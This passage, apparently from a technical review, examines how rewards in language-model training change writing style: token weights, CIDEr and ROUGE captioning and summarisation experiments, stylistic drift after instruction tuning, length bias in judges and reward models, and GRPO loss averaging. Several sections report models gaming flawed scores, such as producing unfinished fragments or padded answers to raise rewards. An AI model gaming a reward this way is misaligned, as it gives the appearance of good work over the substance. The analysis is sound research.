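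This remedy keeps the discount on common words, so the discount alone probably didn't cause the fragments. It seems more likely that the score couldn't detect an unfinished sentence, and that low weights on function words made this flaw easier to exploit. The problem persisted after the remedy was known. *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token* (Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi, 2023) warned that leaving out the marker could add up to 4.1 points of CIDEr-D through trivial fragments and make published results hard to compare.

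Guo and colleagues solved the problem by restricting the model's word choices instead of changing the score. They collected every three- or four-word sequence that occurred at least five times in the training captions. During reinforcement learning, the model could choose only words that continued one of these sequences, which reduced its options at each step from more than 9,000 words to an average of 56.

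No captions from the restricted models had bad endings. With four-word sequences, the restricted second model scored 102.0 on CIDEr, while the unrestricted version scored 105.7 with its fragments and 100.8 without them. Ten volunteers compared the two models' captions for 200 photos, casting 400 votes for the restricted model, 251 for the unrestricted one and 349 for a tie. The restricted model also learned only from the best of ten sampled captions each time, so the restriction may not account for all of the difference.

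### Extra reward for informative words

Most of these experiments gave every word in a caption the same reward. In *Fine-Grained Image Captioning with Global-Local Discriminative Objective*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) gave some words more reward than others, which is closer to a modern token-weighted reward.

Every word's reward started as the caption's CIDEr score. A word received extra reward if it belonged to a distinctive phrase, such as "red stop sign", that also appeared in the human captions. Common words such as "a" and "on" received no extra reward, even in these phrases. This method closely resembles giving content words extra weight, but it adds to the reward instead of multiplying the advantage, and it depends on how rare a word is rather than on its word class.

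These are the results for the stronger of their two base models on 5,000 photos:

| | Ordinary CIDEr reward | CIDEr with a different logarithm | Extra reward for informative words |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 117.0 | 116.8 | 121.0 |
| BLEU-4 | 36.1 | 36.2 | 36.3 |
| Average length in words | 9.33 | 9.29 | 9.41 |
| Number of different captions | 3,589 | 3,582 | 3,448 |

For the middle column, Wu and colleagues changed the base of CIDEr's logarithm from e to 2 to see whether stronger weights on rare phrases would explain the gain. But this multiplies every weight by about 1.44, and cosine similarity doesn't change when all the weights grow by the same factor. The first two columns therefore describe two models with effectively the same reward, and their differences give a rough idea of chance variation, though Wu and colleagues don't mention this use.

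The results are evidence against the worry that extra reward for content words makes prose telegraphic. BLEU-4 compares sequences of up to four words, including articles and prepositions, so it would probably have fallen if the model had dropped many function words. It rose by 0.2, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Average length also barely changed.

One reason may be that the model earned the extra reward only by matching phrases that people had written, so dropping the article from "in the grass" would break the match. A reward based on word class wouldn't have this protection unless it also compared the text with human writing.

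The number of different captions fell by 141, much more than the difference between the first two columns. The extra reward may have led the model to reuse a smaller set of safe, informative phrases, but with the weaker base model the number of different captions rose from 2,713 to 2,765. The team didn't count word classes or ask people to rate fluency, so they could have missed smaller changes in style.

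### Weighted and unweighted scores for summaries

Pasunuru and Bansal (2018), in *Multi-Reward Reinforced Summarization with Saliency and Entailment*, applied a similar idea to summaries of news articles. They modified ROUGE-L, which finds the longest sequence of words that a summary shares with a human one, allowing gaps. A separate network gave each word a weight η for how likely it was to be important. The weighted precision is then

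$$P = \frac{\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{matched}} \eta(w)}{\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{summary}} \eta(w)}$$

Recall has the same form, with the human summary's words in the denominator. When a function word's weight is near zero, keeping or dropping it hardly changes precision or recall, so something other than this score must keep function words in the text.

The weighting network learned from a reading-comprehension dataset, with the words that answer questions treated as important. Answers are typically names, dates and short noun phrases, so the weights probably favoured nouns over verbs. The weights were also noisy, because the network identified the right answer words only 16.87% of the time.

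Using weighted ROUGE as the reward instead of ordinary ROUGE raised the share of important words that the model reproduced from 28.8% to 30.9%. It also raised ordinary ROUGE-1, which counts every word equally, from 39.99 to 40.36. But the model copied slightly more from the articles, as the share of its four-word phrases that were not in the articles fell from 10.2% to 9.5%. Copying could have helped to preserve grammar, since professional journalists wrote the articles.

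Judges also preferred the new model's summaries for readability in 54 of 100 pairs, compared with 33 for an earlier model. But the new model was also rewarded for summaries that followed logically from the human summary, and its training included imitating human summaries to protect readability. The earlier model was trained without reinforcement learning. A system that rewards important words can therefore write readable text, but these ratings don't isolate the effect of the weights.

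Reinforcement learning with an unweighted score can do far more damage. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, trained on ordinary ROUGE-L, which doesn't favour content words. Five people rated each summary of 100 articles from 1 to 10:

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
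| Reinforcement learning only | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only with reinforcement learning had the best ROUGE-1 score and by far the worst readability. Its summaries often ended in short, unfinished sentences, such as "In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its reward had no token weights, so choppy or incomplete sentences after weighted training don't by themselves show that the weights caused them. Training on both objectives restored readability, which is one reason to consider adding a fluency term to a reward.

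### What carries over to large models

The lesson that applies best to newer rewards is that an incomplete score can harm a model's writing. SPICE ignored syntax, CIDEr without an end marker couldn't detect an unfinished sentence, and in both cases the writing got worse in the respect the score didn't measure. Verifiable rewards don't measure most of the prose either, but they don't give points for matching common phrases, so they don't directly favour an ending like "with a". A reward model scores the whole answer and may penalise such an ending.

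The direction of the style shift carries over less well to a multiplier on nouns and verbs, which doesn't encourage models to use function words. The earlier rewards did, because SPICE favoured relations as well as objects and CIDEr rewarded whole phrases. The captions show that a reward for content can produce too many function words, but they don't refute the prediction that a multiplier can produce too few.

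Large models also start with far more knowledge of ordinary English than the captioning model that Liu and colleagues trained, which had a single recurrent layer and a vocabulary of 8,855 words and learned language from short captions. A large model will normally give an ending like "with a" a tiny probability, so training will seldom sample and reinforce it. This makes a sudden collapse into fragments less likely. Prior knowledge of English offers less protection against shifts between two fluent options, such as "check blood pressure" and "check your blood pressure", because the model may already use both.

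The models that Guo and colleagues studied also had no bad endings before reinforcement learning, but almost half of their captions had them afterwards, so good prose before training does not guarantee good prose after it. The team later replaced its list of allowed sequences with a small recurrent language model that blocked improbable words during training. The second captioning model then scored 105.9 on CIDEr with no bad endings, compared with 105.7 when it had them. A better model of ordinary language can apparently remove the fault without lowering the score.

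A KL penalty is a gentler way to use a language model, because it discourages improbable words instead of blocking them. As with the bonus for nouns, the result depends heavily on the coefficient. Suppose the reference model ends one answer in 10,000 with a fragment, and a flawed reward gives those answers an extra 0.1. With a coefficient of 0.05, the best policy would still end fewer than one answer in 1,000 with a fragment. With a coefficient of 0.001, it would end nearly every answer with one. None of the captioning and summarisation experiments tested such a penalty, so they can't show how close real training would come to either result.

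## Know how ordinary training already changes density

The captioning and summarisation models were small, and each learned a single task. A modern language model goes through several more stages of training after it has learned to predict text. Its prose often becomes denser along the way, even if nobody gives content words extra weight, and anyone who ignores this will overstate the effect of the weights. Suppose a model uses 200 nouns per 1,000 words before a training run and 225 after a run with extra weight on nouns. If the same run without the weights would have ended at 215, ordinary training added 15 nouns and the weights added only 10. (These numbers are invented.)

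A base model has only learned to predict text. Developers then usually apply supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers, followed by preference training and often verifiable-reward training. Researchers tend to call the result an instruction-tuned model whichever stages it has been through, which makes it hard to say which stage changed the prose.

### Instruction-tuned models and nominal style

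In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic papers. They gave the first passage to six models, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared each continuation with what the human author had written next. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 in two sizes. After the team removed refusals and answers too short to use, 8,290 texts had continuations from all six models.

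The team counted 66 of Biber's features. These are some of the largest differences between GPT-4o and the human authors:

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to people | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses | "He circles the ring, *evading the blows*" | 5.3 times | 1.38 |
| "That" clauses as subjects | "*That the firm failed* surprised nobody" | 2.6 times | 0.77 |
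| Nominalisations | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times | 1.23 |
| Phrases joined by "and" | "costs and benefits" | 1.9 times | 0.81 |

The effect size is the average difference measured in standard deviations, so 1.38 is very large. The instruction-tuned Llama models had the same preferences, mostly to a lesser degree, while the Llama base models stayed near human rates. The 70-billion-parameter models showed much the same departures from human style as the 8-billion-parameter ones.

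Only some of these habits raise lexical density. A participial clause does, because it replaces a conjunction. "The boxer dances around the ring and evades heavy blows" has six content words out of ten, and "The boxer dances around the ring, evading heavy blows" has six out of nine. GPT-4o also used passives without a named agent at about half the human rate, which probably raises density too, since a passive needs an auxiliary. But nominalisations can lower density, as in the earlier example of the bankrupt firm, so a model's style could become much more nominal with little change in lexical density.

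Reinhart and colleagues had only the starting model and the finished one, so they could not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training. They say they couldn't narrow down the cause further because the companies hadn't publicly documented their instruction tuning.

Base models are closer to people in only some respects. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026), in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, had six model families continue 42,000 medical abstracts from the years before ChatGPT. For each word, they counted how many 50-word stretches of text contained it. On this measure, the instruction-tuned version was closer to human writing than the base version in five of the six families. When they counted only content words, the base version was closer in four.

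The largest excesses were in function words. The share of stretches containing "these" was 16 percentage points higher in instruction-tuned text than in human text. The gap was 12 points for "to" before a verb and about 8 points each for "the" and "a". Common words can show larger percentage-point differences, so this ranking exaggerates their importance. Still, the increases for "the" and "a" are evidence against a general loss of articles. In scientific abstracts, ordinary training seems to produce noun-heavy prose rather than prose that drops function words.

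Juzek and colleagues also propose a score for the part of a shift that comes from training after the base stage:

$$\text{TPS} = \min(I - H,\; I - B) - \max(0,\; B - H)$$

H, B and I are the shares of human, base and instruction-tuned stretches that contain the word. If they are 10%, 12% and 20%, the score is 8 − 2 = 6 points. TPS stands for Triangulated Preference Shift, but the score covers supervised fine-tuning as well as preference training.

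This score can hide a real effect when B is the unweighted model and I is the weighted model, so the plain difference I − B is the right measure for that comparison. I − B already leaves out B's excess over human usage, and the score's last term subtracts that excess again. Suppose people use a word in 10% of stretches, the unweighted model in 18% and the weighted model in 20%. The score is 2 − 8 = −6, although the weights raised the word's use by 2 points.

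### Variation by model, genre and language

In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) ran a similar experiment with 16 models, using Biber's dimensions instead of single features. They used 500 English texts and 676 Czech ones, according to their companion paper *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025). They gave each model the first 500 words of a text to continue, then compared the continuation with the rest of the original.

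Human texts also change from beginning to end. The later part of an English text scored on average 1.5 points lower on Dimension 1 than the first 500 words, which means it was slightly more informational. Milička and colleagues therefore measured each model's shift against this natural variation:

$$b_d = \frac{\overline{\Delta v_d}}{\text{SE}(I_d)}$$

The numerator is the average difference between the human and model continuations on dimension d. The denominator is the standard error of the difference between the two parts of the human texts.

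In English, most models moved towards the informational end of Dimension 1 and away from the abstract style of Dimension 5. They also moved towards explicit reference on Dimension 3, which contrasts phrases that spell out what they refer to with words like "here" and "later". They hardly moved on Dimension 2, which measures narrative. A base model, Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, was the best match overall. Another base model, OpenAI's davinci-002, did very well on Dimension 3, where most others failed.

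The instruction-tuned version of the same Llama model completely failed to match the register of some texts. Its continuations of these texts scored near −30 on Dimension 1 whatever the original's register, about twice as far from zero as the academic prose in Biber's data. A modest average shift may therefore come from a few answers in a drastically different register.

The shifts also depended on genre. When the team compared two versions of GPT-3.5, one that continues text directly and one that works as a chat model, the shifts on Dimensions 1 and 2 came mainly from fiction, while press and academic texts changed little. OpenAI had instruction-tuned both versions, so neither is a true base model, and the comparison is better evidence about chat training and prompts than about instruction tuning as a whole. But it suggests that a test on technical questions alone could miss most of a shift.

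The prompt also affects style. Milička and colleagues gave base models only the text, but they also instructed chat models to continue it in the same style for at least 5,000 words. Some of the gap between base and tuned models may therefore come from the instruction. When the team replaced this short instruction with ChatGPT's long system prompt, GPT-3.5's style became closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own earlier style. Sampling temperature, which controls how random the word choices are, had no systematic effect.

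The shifts were much larger in Czech. The best Czech result, from Claude 3 Opus, was an overall shift of almost 40, which even the worst models barely exceeded in English. Part of this gap is an artefact of the score, which combines eight dimensions for Czech but six for English. The score also depends on the number of texts, because standard errors shrink as that number grows. Together these differences would inflate the Czech score by about a third for shifts of the same size, far too little to explain the gap.

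The direction of the shift also differed in Czech, which has its own set of dimensions. Models showed no consistent shift on the first dimension, which runs from dynamic to static prose, but most became more factual and less attitudinal, and addressed the reader less. A designer whose product works in several languages can't assume that the background shift in English applies to the others.

### Compressed prose in newer models

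The models in all these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, tested newer ones and looked for constructions that psychologists have linked to difficult reading. Many of them are also short ways to say something:

| Construction | Example | Longer alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Object relative clause without "that" | "the book the professor wrote" | "the book that the professor wrote" |
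| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" | "put it in the calendar" |
| Inanimate subject with a verb for living things | "this asymmetry bites" | "this asymmetry causes a problem" |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "community service honor cord" | "honor cord for community service" |

Clark and colleagues also measured the distance between grammatically linked words, such as a verb and its subject, adjusted for sentence length. To gauge how unusual the word sequences were, they measured the share of adjacent word pairs that never occur in a large reference collection and how badly a simple statistical model predicted the text.

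The study tested 14 models, of which nine were large and recent (four Claude models, three versions of GPT-5.6, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5) and five were small open models from the Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 families. Twelve of the models each held ten chats with a simulated user, the nine large ones each worked on five coding projects, and all 14 together wrote 980 essays on seven school assignments. The human comparison texts were film and television subtitles for chat, Stack Exchange posts for coding, and 2,934 highly rated student essays for the school assignments.

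All nine large models used more rare word sequences and more inanimate subjects than people did. Most also had longer distances between linked words, more stacked nouns and, in conversation, more relative clauses without "that". But the human texts are an imperfect match. Film dialogue seldom covers topics like savings accounts, so a model explaining them will need more phrases like "money market funds". The team did not count inanimate subjects in the subtitles or the Stack Exchange posts, so the human comparison for that construction uses only the essays.

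Clark and colleagues translated every sentence into Japanese and back by machine to hold the content fixed. If a construction becomes rarer after the round trip, the same content could have been expressed without it. For almost all of the large models, rare word pairs were more common before the round trip than after it, and the same largely held for nouns used as verbs, inanimate subjects and relative clauses without "that". Relative clauses with "that" were rarer before the round trip, so the models were leaving out an optional function word, not just using more relative clauses.

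Machine translation tends to replace unusual wording with common wording, so some of these changes would occur with any text. Text from the small models (the Llama models and the Olmo base model), which serves as a rough check, changed little on the measures of rare wording. This suggests that translation alone doesn't explain the larger changes elsewhere. The evidence on stacked nouns is weaker because, although they became less common after translation in chat and coding, the change in the essays was significant for only two models.

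Dropping "that" directly increases density. "The book that the professor wrote" has three content words out of six, and without "that" it has three out of five. Stacked nouns leave out prepositions and articles in the same way. Both make text slightly more telegraphic, but a designer who finds them in a weighted model can't assume the weights caused them. We can't be sure that the Claude and GPT models had no token weights, because their developers keep much of their training secret. The Olmo models are more informative because their developers publish the training process and data.

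Within the Olmo family, the changes under translation were smallest in the base model, larger in the instruct model, and largest in the reasoning model, Olmo Think, where they were as large as in the frontier models. The three models aren't successive stages of one run, so this order doesn't show a steady build-up over training. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, explains that they trained the instruct model on top of a supervised checkpoint from the reasoning model. The two finished models therefore branch from a shared stage, and comparing them can't show what reasoning training adds to a finished instruct model. Olmo Think also ran with a different system prompt in the chats and essays, because its software discarded the one the team had written.

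Density can also fall between versions. Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than Claude Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons (seven measures in three settings), and in eight of those 19 the 95% intervals didn't overlap. The cause isn't public. If a company adds token weights to its next model and compares it with the last one, a change of this size in either direction could come from something other than the weights.

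### Overused words and the taste of raters

Changes in word choice are easier to trace than changes in grammar. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overuses and that became much more common in medical abstracts between 2020 and 2024. "Delves" rose from 0.2 to 14.4 per million words. The 21 words were much rarer in the human texts they checked, including news and Wikipedia, than in ChatGPT's abstracts, so imitation of the original training data is unlikely to explain the overuse.

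The model's basic design is also an unlikely cause. Juzek and Ward measured how well Llama 2 predicted different abstracts, using a score that is lower for more expected text. The base version gave human and ChatGPT-written abstracts almost the same score, 1.62 and 1.63. The chat version, which has the same design, gave them 1.05 and 0.89. Something in the later training had made the model better at predicting text in ChatGPT's style, though not necessarily these 21 words.

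Their first attempt to test human taste was inconclusive. Participants in India chose between abstracts with and without the words and showed no significant preference overall, but they tended to reject abstracts with "delve" in the first sentence, perhaps because they already associated the word with AI.

Juzek and Ward (2025) then ran a larger test in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*. They had the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model continue 9,853 medical abstracts and compared the word counts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 occurrences per million words in the base model to 51.4 in the tuned one, and "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. They then used the tuned model to generate many versions of 50 other abstracts and chose 30 pairs of about equal length, in which one version contained many of the words the tuned model favoured and the other few.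 They recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, as stand-ins for the workers who rate answers for AI companies.

Excluding careless participants left 4,039 ratings. The version with more of the favoured words won 52.4% of the time. It won 46.6% of the pairs that included "nuanced" and 54.5% of the remaining pairs.

Juzek and Ward report the 52.4% as highly significant, but their main test treats every rating as independent, even though one person could rate 20 pairs. They also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs. It gives the same 52.4%, with a z-value of 33.2, but that z-value compares the share with zero rather than with 50%. It implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the share is only 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which could easily be chance. The experiment therefore doesn't establish the preference, though it may well be real.

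Training can amplify even this small a preference, so raters who barely favour a style could produce a model that uses it constantly. Suppose a reward model reproduces the 52.4% exactly. Under the usual assumption that the odds of winning grow exponentially with the difference in reward, the favoured version gets a reward ln(0.524/0.476), or about 0.10, higher than the other. Training with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.05 then multiplies that version's odds by e^1.9, or nearly 7. This is a new calculation that assumes training runs to its optimum, so it gives an upper limit rather than a forecast.

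None of this shows that raters like dense prose. The pairs differed in vocabulary, and nobody measured whether the preferred versions had more nouns or fewer function words.

### What might cause the shift

The demonstrations used in supervised fine-tuning are a strong candidate for the cause of the first part of the shift. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) traces the Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 models through training and finds that many differences in form between their texts become pronounced during this stage. *Not X, but When* (2026) finds that a Mandarin construction that models overuse became more frequent at the same stage in all five model families tested.

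If other models wrote the demonstrations, the new model may inherit their habits. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language -- It Restructures It* (2026) reports an extreme case in which a model trained repeatedly on its own output. By the end, its use of passives had fallen by 55.5%, which resembles GPT-4o's low rate, and its use of discourse markers had more than doubled. Few developers would train a model this way, so the experiment shows a possible mechanism but doesn't show how large the effect usually is.

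Preference training then makes some habits more common and others less common. The Mandarin construction became more frequent again after DPO in both models with an available checkpoint. In the public preference data for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, preferred answers were 14.7% and 26.5% more likely to contain it than rejected ones, so the bias was already in the data before training started. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) found that preference training made models less likely to match a user's informal register in all ten model lineages tested, which fits the drift away from conversational prose.

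The preferences that shape a model's style don't have to come from humans, since developers increasingly use language models as judges, including for Olmo 3. A reward model could exaggerate a preference or introduce a new one, but these studies don't directly test whether this happens with density. A style can spread without a separate reward model, since DPO doesn't use one.

Clark and colleagues suggest that pressure for short answers during verifiable-reward training is another cause. Limits on length favour compact wording, and a checker that scores only the result doesn't counter this. In a separate experiment, they found that a length penalty made a small model use the shorter of two equivalent constructions. This explanation fits the newest models better than older ones. GPT-4o and Llama 3 already had a noun-heavy style, though models of their generation relied heavily on preference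 training, which tends to reward longer answers.

Studies of open models have so far found little effect from the verifiable-reward stage. It barely changed how often OLMo 2 matched a user's dialect. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), a study of AI-written fiction, found that a measure of thematic variety fell during supervised fine-tuning and DPO and then stayed the same. But neither result concerns stacked nouns or dropped function words, and frontier models probably receive far more verifiable-reward training. It seems most likely that demonstrations and preferences caused an older shift towards nominal style, and that training on tasks with checkable answers caused a separate, newer shift towards compression. No one has yet followed both shifts through a single training run.

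The same kind of training can also make a habit more common in one company's models and less common in another's. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays and found 10.6 per 1,000 words for GPT-4.1 and none for Meta's tuned Llama models, although a Llama base model produced a few. An estimate of background change taken from someone else's model could therefore have the wrong sign as well as the wrong size.

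Before training, designers can get some idea of how unweighted training will change a model's density by counting word classes in the demonstrations and in the preferred and rejected answers. If preferred answers have more nouns and fewer articles than rejected ones, unweighted training will probably shift the model in that direction. In DPO, extra weight on nouns would then mostly change how fast the model shifts.

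## Separate changes in length from changes in density

Preferred and rejected answers often differ in length as well as in word classes, and training can make a model's answers much longer or shorter. A reader might find either a long answer or a dense one hard going, but length and density can move in opposite directions. Here is some advice for a patient in three versions:

> **Original.** You should take the tablets with food, because they can upset your stomach.
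>
> **Short.** Take tablets with food. Can upset stomach.
>
> **Long.** You should take the tablets with food, because they can upset your stomach, and if they do, you should call us and we will find you a different medicine.

| | Original | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 13 | 7 | 29 |
| Content words | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Function words | 8 | 2 | 20 |
| Lexical density | 38% | 71% | 31% |

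The short version is almost twice as dense as the original but adds no information. The long version has nearly twice as many content words and adds a useful instruction, yet its density is lower. A designer should therefore report the number of content words and function words per answer alongside the density. If density rises while the number of content words stays the same, the model has only cut function words.

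### Verbosity in preference training

Early preference training made answers much longer. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama models with 7 billion parameters using PPO and three reward models, one for each kind of question:

| | Web questions | Technical questions | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before PPO | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
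| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, ordinary reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

For the third row, they sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after training within each bin. On web questions, rewards for answers of the same length hardly rose. The technical answers were already close to the length limit, so the model had less to gain from lengthening them.

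The length-only reward in the last row ignored content and was highest at a target length. In simulated ratings, it worked about as well as a reward model trained on preferences. Longer answers can't fully explain this result. On web questions, the model trained on length alone averaged 118 tokens, about half as many as the model trained on the ordinary reward. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%.

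Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model learned to be more descriptive instead. Without the penalty, the answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%. Pressure on length can therefore change what a model writes. It could also change the density of its writing, but the study didn't count word classes.

Their binning method is also useful for measuring density. If a model's short answers are denser than its long ones, a change in the mix of lengths shifts the average density, just as a change in the mix of questions does. Comparing answers of similar length removes this effect. But the weights might have caused the shift by making answers shorter, so both the overall and the length-matched comparisons are worth reporting.

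DPO can magnify small differences in length. In the dialogue data that Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) used in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a gap of 5%. In their summarisation data, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2, a gap of 8%. Yet the trained models' answers were about twice as long as those in the data. If DPO magnifies differences in word class in the same way, a small excess of nouns in the preferred answers could lead to a large shift towards nouns.

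Park and colleagues reduced the problem by adding the difference in length to DPO's loss, so that a pair has less influence when its preferred answer is the longer one. They compared the corrected models with ordinary DPO models trained with a stronger KL penalty to give answers of the same average length. The corrected models' win rates were nearly 20% higher for dialogue and nearly 15% higher for summaries. They had also moved further from the reference model, so two models with equally long answers may have drifted by very different amounts.

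*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) argues that DPO's loss is itself sensitive to length, so the preference data is not the only cause of longer answers. Correcting for this sensitivity shortened answers by 10–40%.

### Length bias in newer judges and reward models

Many language models that act as judges still favour longer answers. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), four model judges picked the longer summary in about 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner, although it was only 13 or 14 words longer on average. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that, among medical answers to the same question, doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places higher. In six-turn conversations the difference was three places.

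Longer answers may also be better, so these figures don't measure bias alone. *Judging the Judges* (2026) comes closer to isolating bias by using some pairs in which the longer answer contains filler and others in which the shorter one is incomplete. Most of its five judges leaned towards longer answers overall, but Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. When the shorter answer was incomplete, each judge chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

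Reward models now differ even more in how they treat length. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them on school maths questions. Each question had a wrong answer (184 words on average), a concise right answer (171 words) and a padded right answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model would prefer the right answer to the wrong one equally often whether the right answer was concise or padded. The oldest model chose the concise right answer only about half the time, but usually chose the padded one. Several newer models chose the right answer less often when it was padded.

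The developers of the newer reward models selected training data to remove the preference for verbosity, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Training with one of these models might make prose shorter and denser even without token weights. A designer can check for this by using the reward model to score concise and padded versions of the same answer.

Correcting for length can also change how confident a model sounds. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model using GRPO and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens. The penalty shortened answers, but the model also expressed more confidence and got fewer open-ended trivia questions right. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so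 the penalty caused the shift. A designer who adds token weights and a length penalty in the same run could easily attribute this overconfidence to the weights by mistake.

### How averaging the loss affects length

The way training software averages the loss can also change length. Suppose a group has two right answers, of 200 and 400 tokens, and two wrong ones, of 100 and 300 tokens. The advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. The table gives the push on each token in thousandths, where |y| is the length of the answer:

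| Method | Divisor | Right, 200 tokens | Right, 400 tokens | Wrong, 100 tokens | Wrong, 300 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO: average within each answer | 4 × \|y\| | +1.25 | +0.63 | −2.50 | −0.83 |
| DAPO: average over all tokens in the group | 1,000 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Dr. GRPO: constant divisor | 4 × 1,000 | +0.25 | +0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

GRPO reinforces the tokens of the shorter right answer twice as strongly as those of the longer one, and it suppresses the tokens of the longer wrong answer only a third as strongly as those of the shorter one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* that this favours short right answers and long wrong ones.

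Their correction, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), divides by a constant, such as the maximum number of tokens allowed. It also stops dividing advantages by the group's standard deviation. The table leaves out this second change to isolate the effect of length. The smaller numbers in the last row matter little, because the Adam optimiser largely cancels a constant scale.

DAPO weights all tokens in a group equally, but it divides by the group's total length, so a token has less weight in a group of long answers than in a group of short ones. Dr. GRPO avoids this dependence on length too.

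Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on maths problems, using a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. Under GRPO, answers kept growing even as the reward improved more slowly. Dr. GRPO prevented this runaway growth and made wrong answers much shorter. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also found that wrong answers tended to be longer than right ones when a Qwen3 model trained with GRPO's averaging.

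The bias doesn't always have a large effect. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that right and wrong answers roughly balance in a single GRPO step. It predicts shorter answers when accuracy is high and longer ones when accuracy is low. It reports a stronger effect in GSPO, a related algorithm that clips updates for whole answers instead of single tokens.

This averaging could also change density. If the 200-token right answer states the same facts as the 400-token one but leaves out optional words, GRPO reinforces each of its tokens twice as strongly. Wrong answers have the opposite effect, because GRPO penalizes each token more strongly in the compact ones. The net result depends on the model's accuracy, so an unweighted model could become denser as its accuracy improves. PPO users should check for this too, because all five open-source PPO implementations that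 Liu and colleagues examined divided the loss by the answer's length, although PPO's formula doesn't.

### Rescale the weights in each answer

Token weights can introduce a length bias even when the averaging has none. In the three versions of the advice about tablets, suppose each word is one token and nouns and verbs have a weight of 2:

| | Original | Short | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 13 | 7 | 29 |
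| Total weight | 18 | 12 | 37 |
| Average weight | 1.38 | 1.71 | 1.28 |

With uniform weights, the average weight per token would be 1 in each version. Doubling the weight of nouns and verbs makes the short version's average about a third higher than the long version's. If all three versions score well, the weighting reinforces the short version most relative to its length, in addition to any effect on individual word choices.

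Dividing each answer's weights by their average, as suggested earlier, also removes this bias, as long as the weighted and unweighted runs use the same divisor for the loss.

Dividing each answer's loss by its total token weight, as in an ordinary weighted average, would give every answer a total weight of 1 whatever its length, which brings back GRPO's length bias. If only the weighted run did this, the two runs would differ in length bias as well as in token weights.

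As a side effect, rescaling gives the same noun less weight in dense prose. A noun gets a weight of 1.17 in the short version and 1.57 in the long one, though in each it still gets twice the weight of a function word.

A published scheme may preserve the total reward without preserving it within each answer. In *GTPO and GRPO-S* (2025), Tan, Wang and colleagues give more reward to uncertain tokens in right answers:

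$$\tilde r_{i,t} = \alpha_1 + \alpha_2\,d_t\,\frac{H_{i,t}}{\sum_k H_{k,t}}$$

H is the entropy at position t of answer i, and d is the number of right answers that are at least t tokens long. If α₁ and α₂ add up to 1, the rewards at each position add up to d, just as they would if every token had a reward of 1. Suppose three right answers have entropies of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.2 at their 50th token, and α₁ and α₂ are both 0.5. The rewards for those tokens are 0.65, 0.95 and 1.40, which add up to 3.

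But an answer with high entropy at most positions can still get more reward per token than the others. Once the other right answers have ended, each remaining token in the longest one gets a reward of exactly 1, regardless of its entropy.

Tan and colleagues also state that GRPO favours longer correct answers, which contradicts Liu and colleagues. With GRPO's usual averaging, each token in a correct answer gets less reinforcement as the answer gets longer, so Liu and colleagues seem to be right on this point.

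### An experiment with a length penalty

The best evidence that pressure on length can change grammar comes from Clark and colleagues, who also found compressed prose in newer models. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, to turn structured descriptions of events into English sentences. Given a mailing event with "he", "a book" and "the kids", for example, the model could correctly write either "He mailed the kids a book" or "He mailed a book to the kids", which is one token longer.

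The reward was

$$R = c \cdot f - \lambda\,|y|$$

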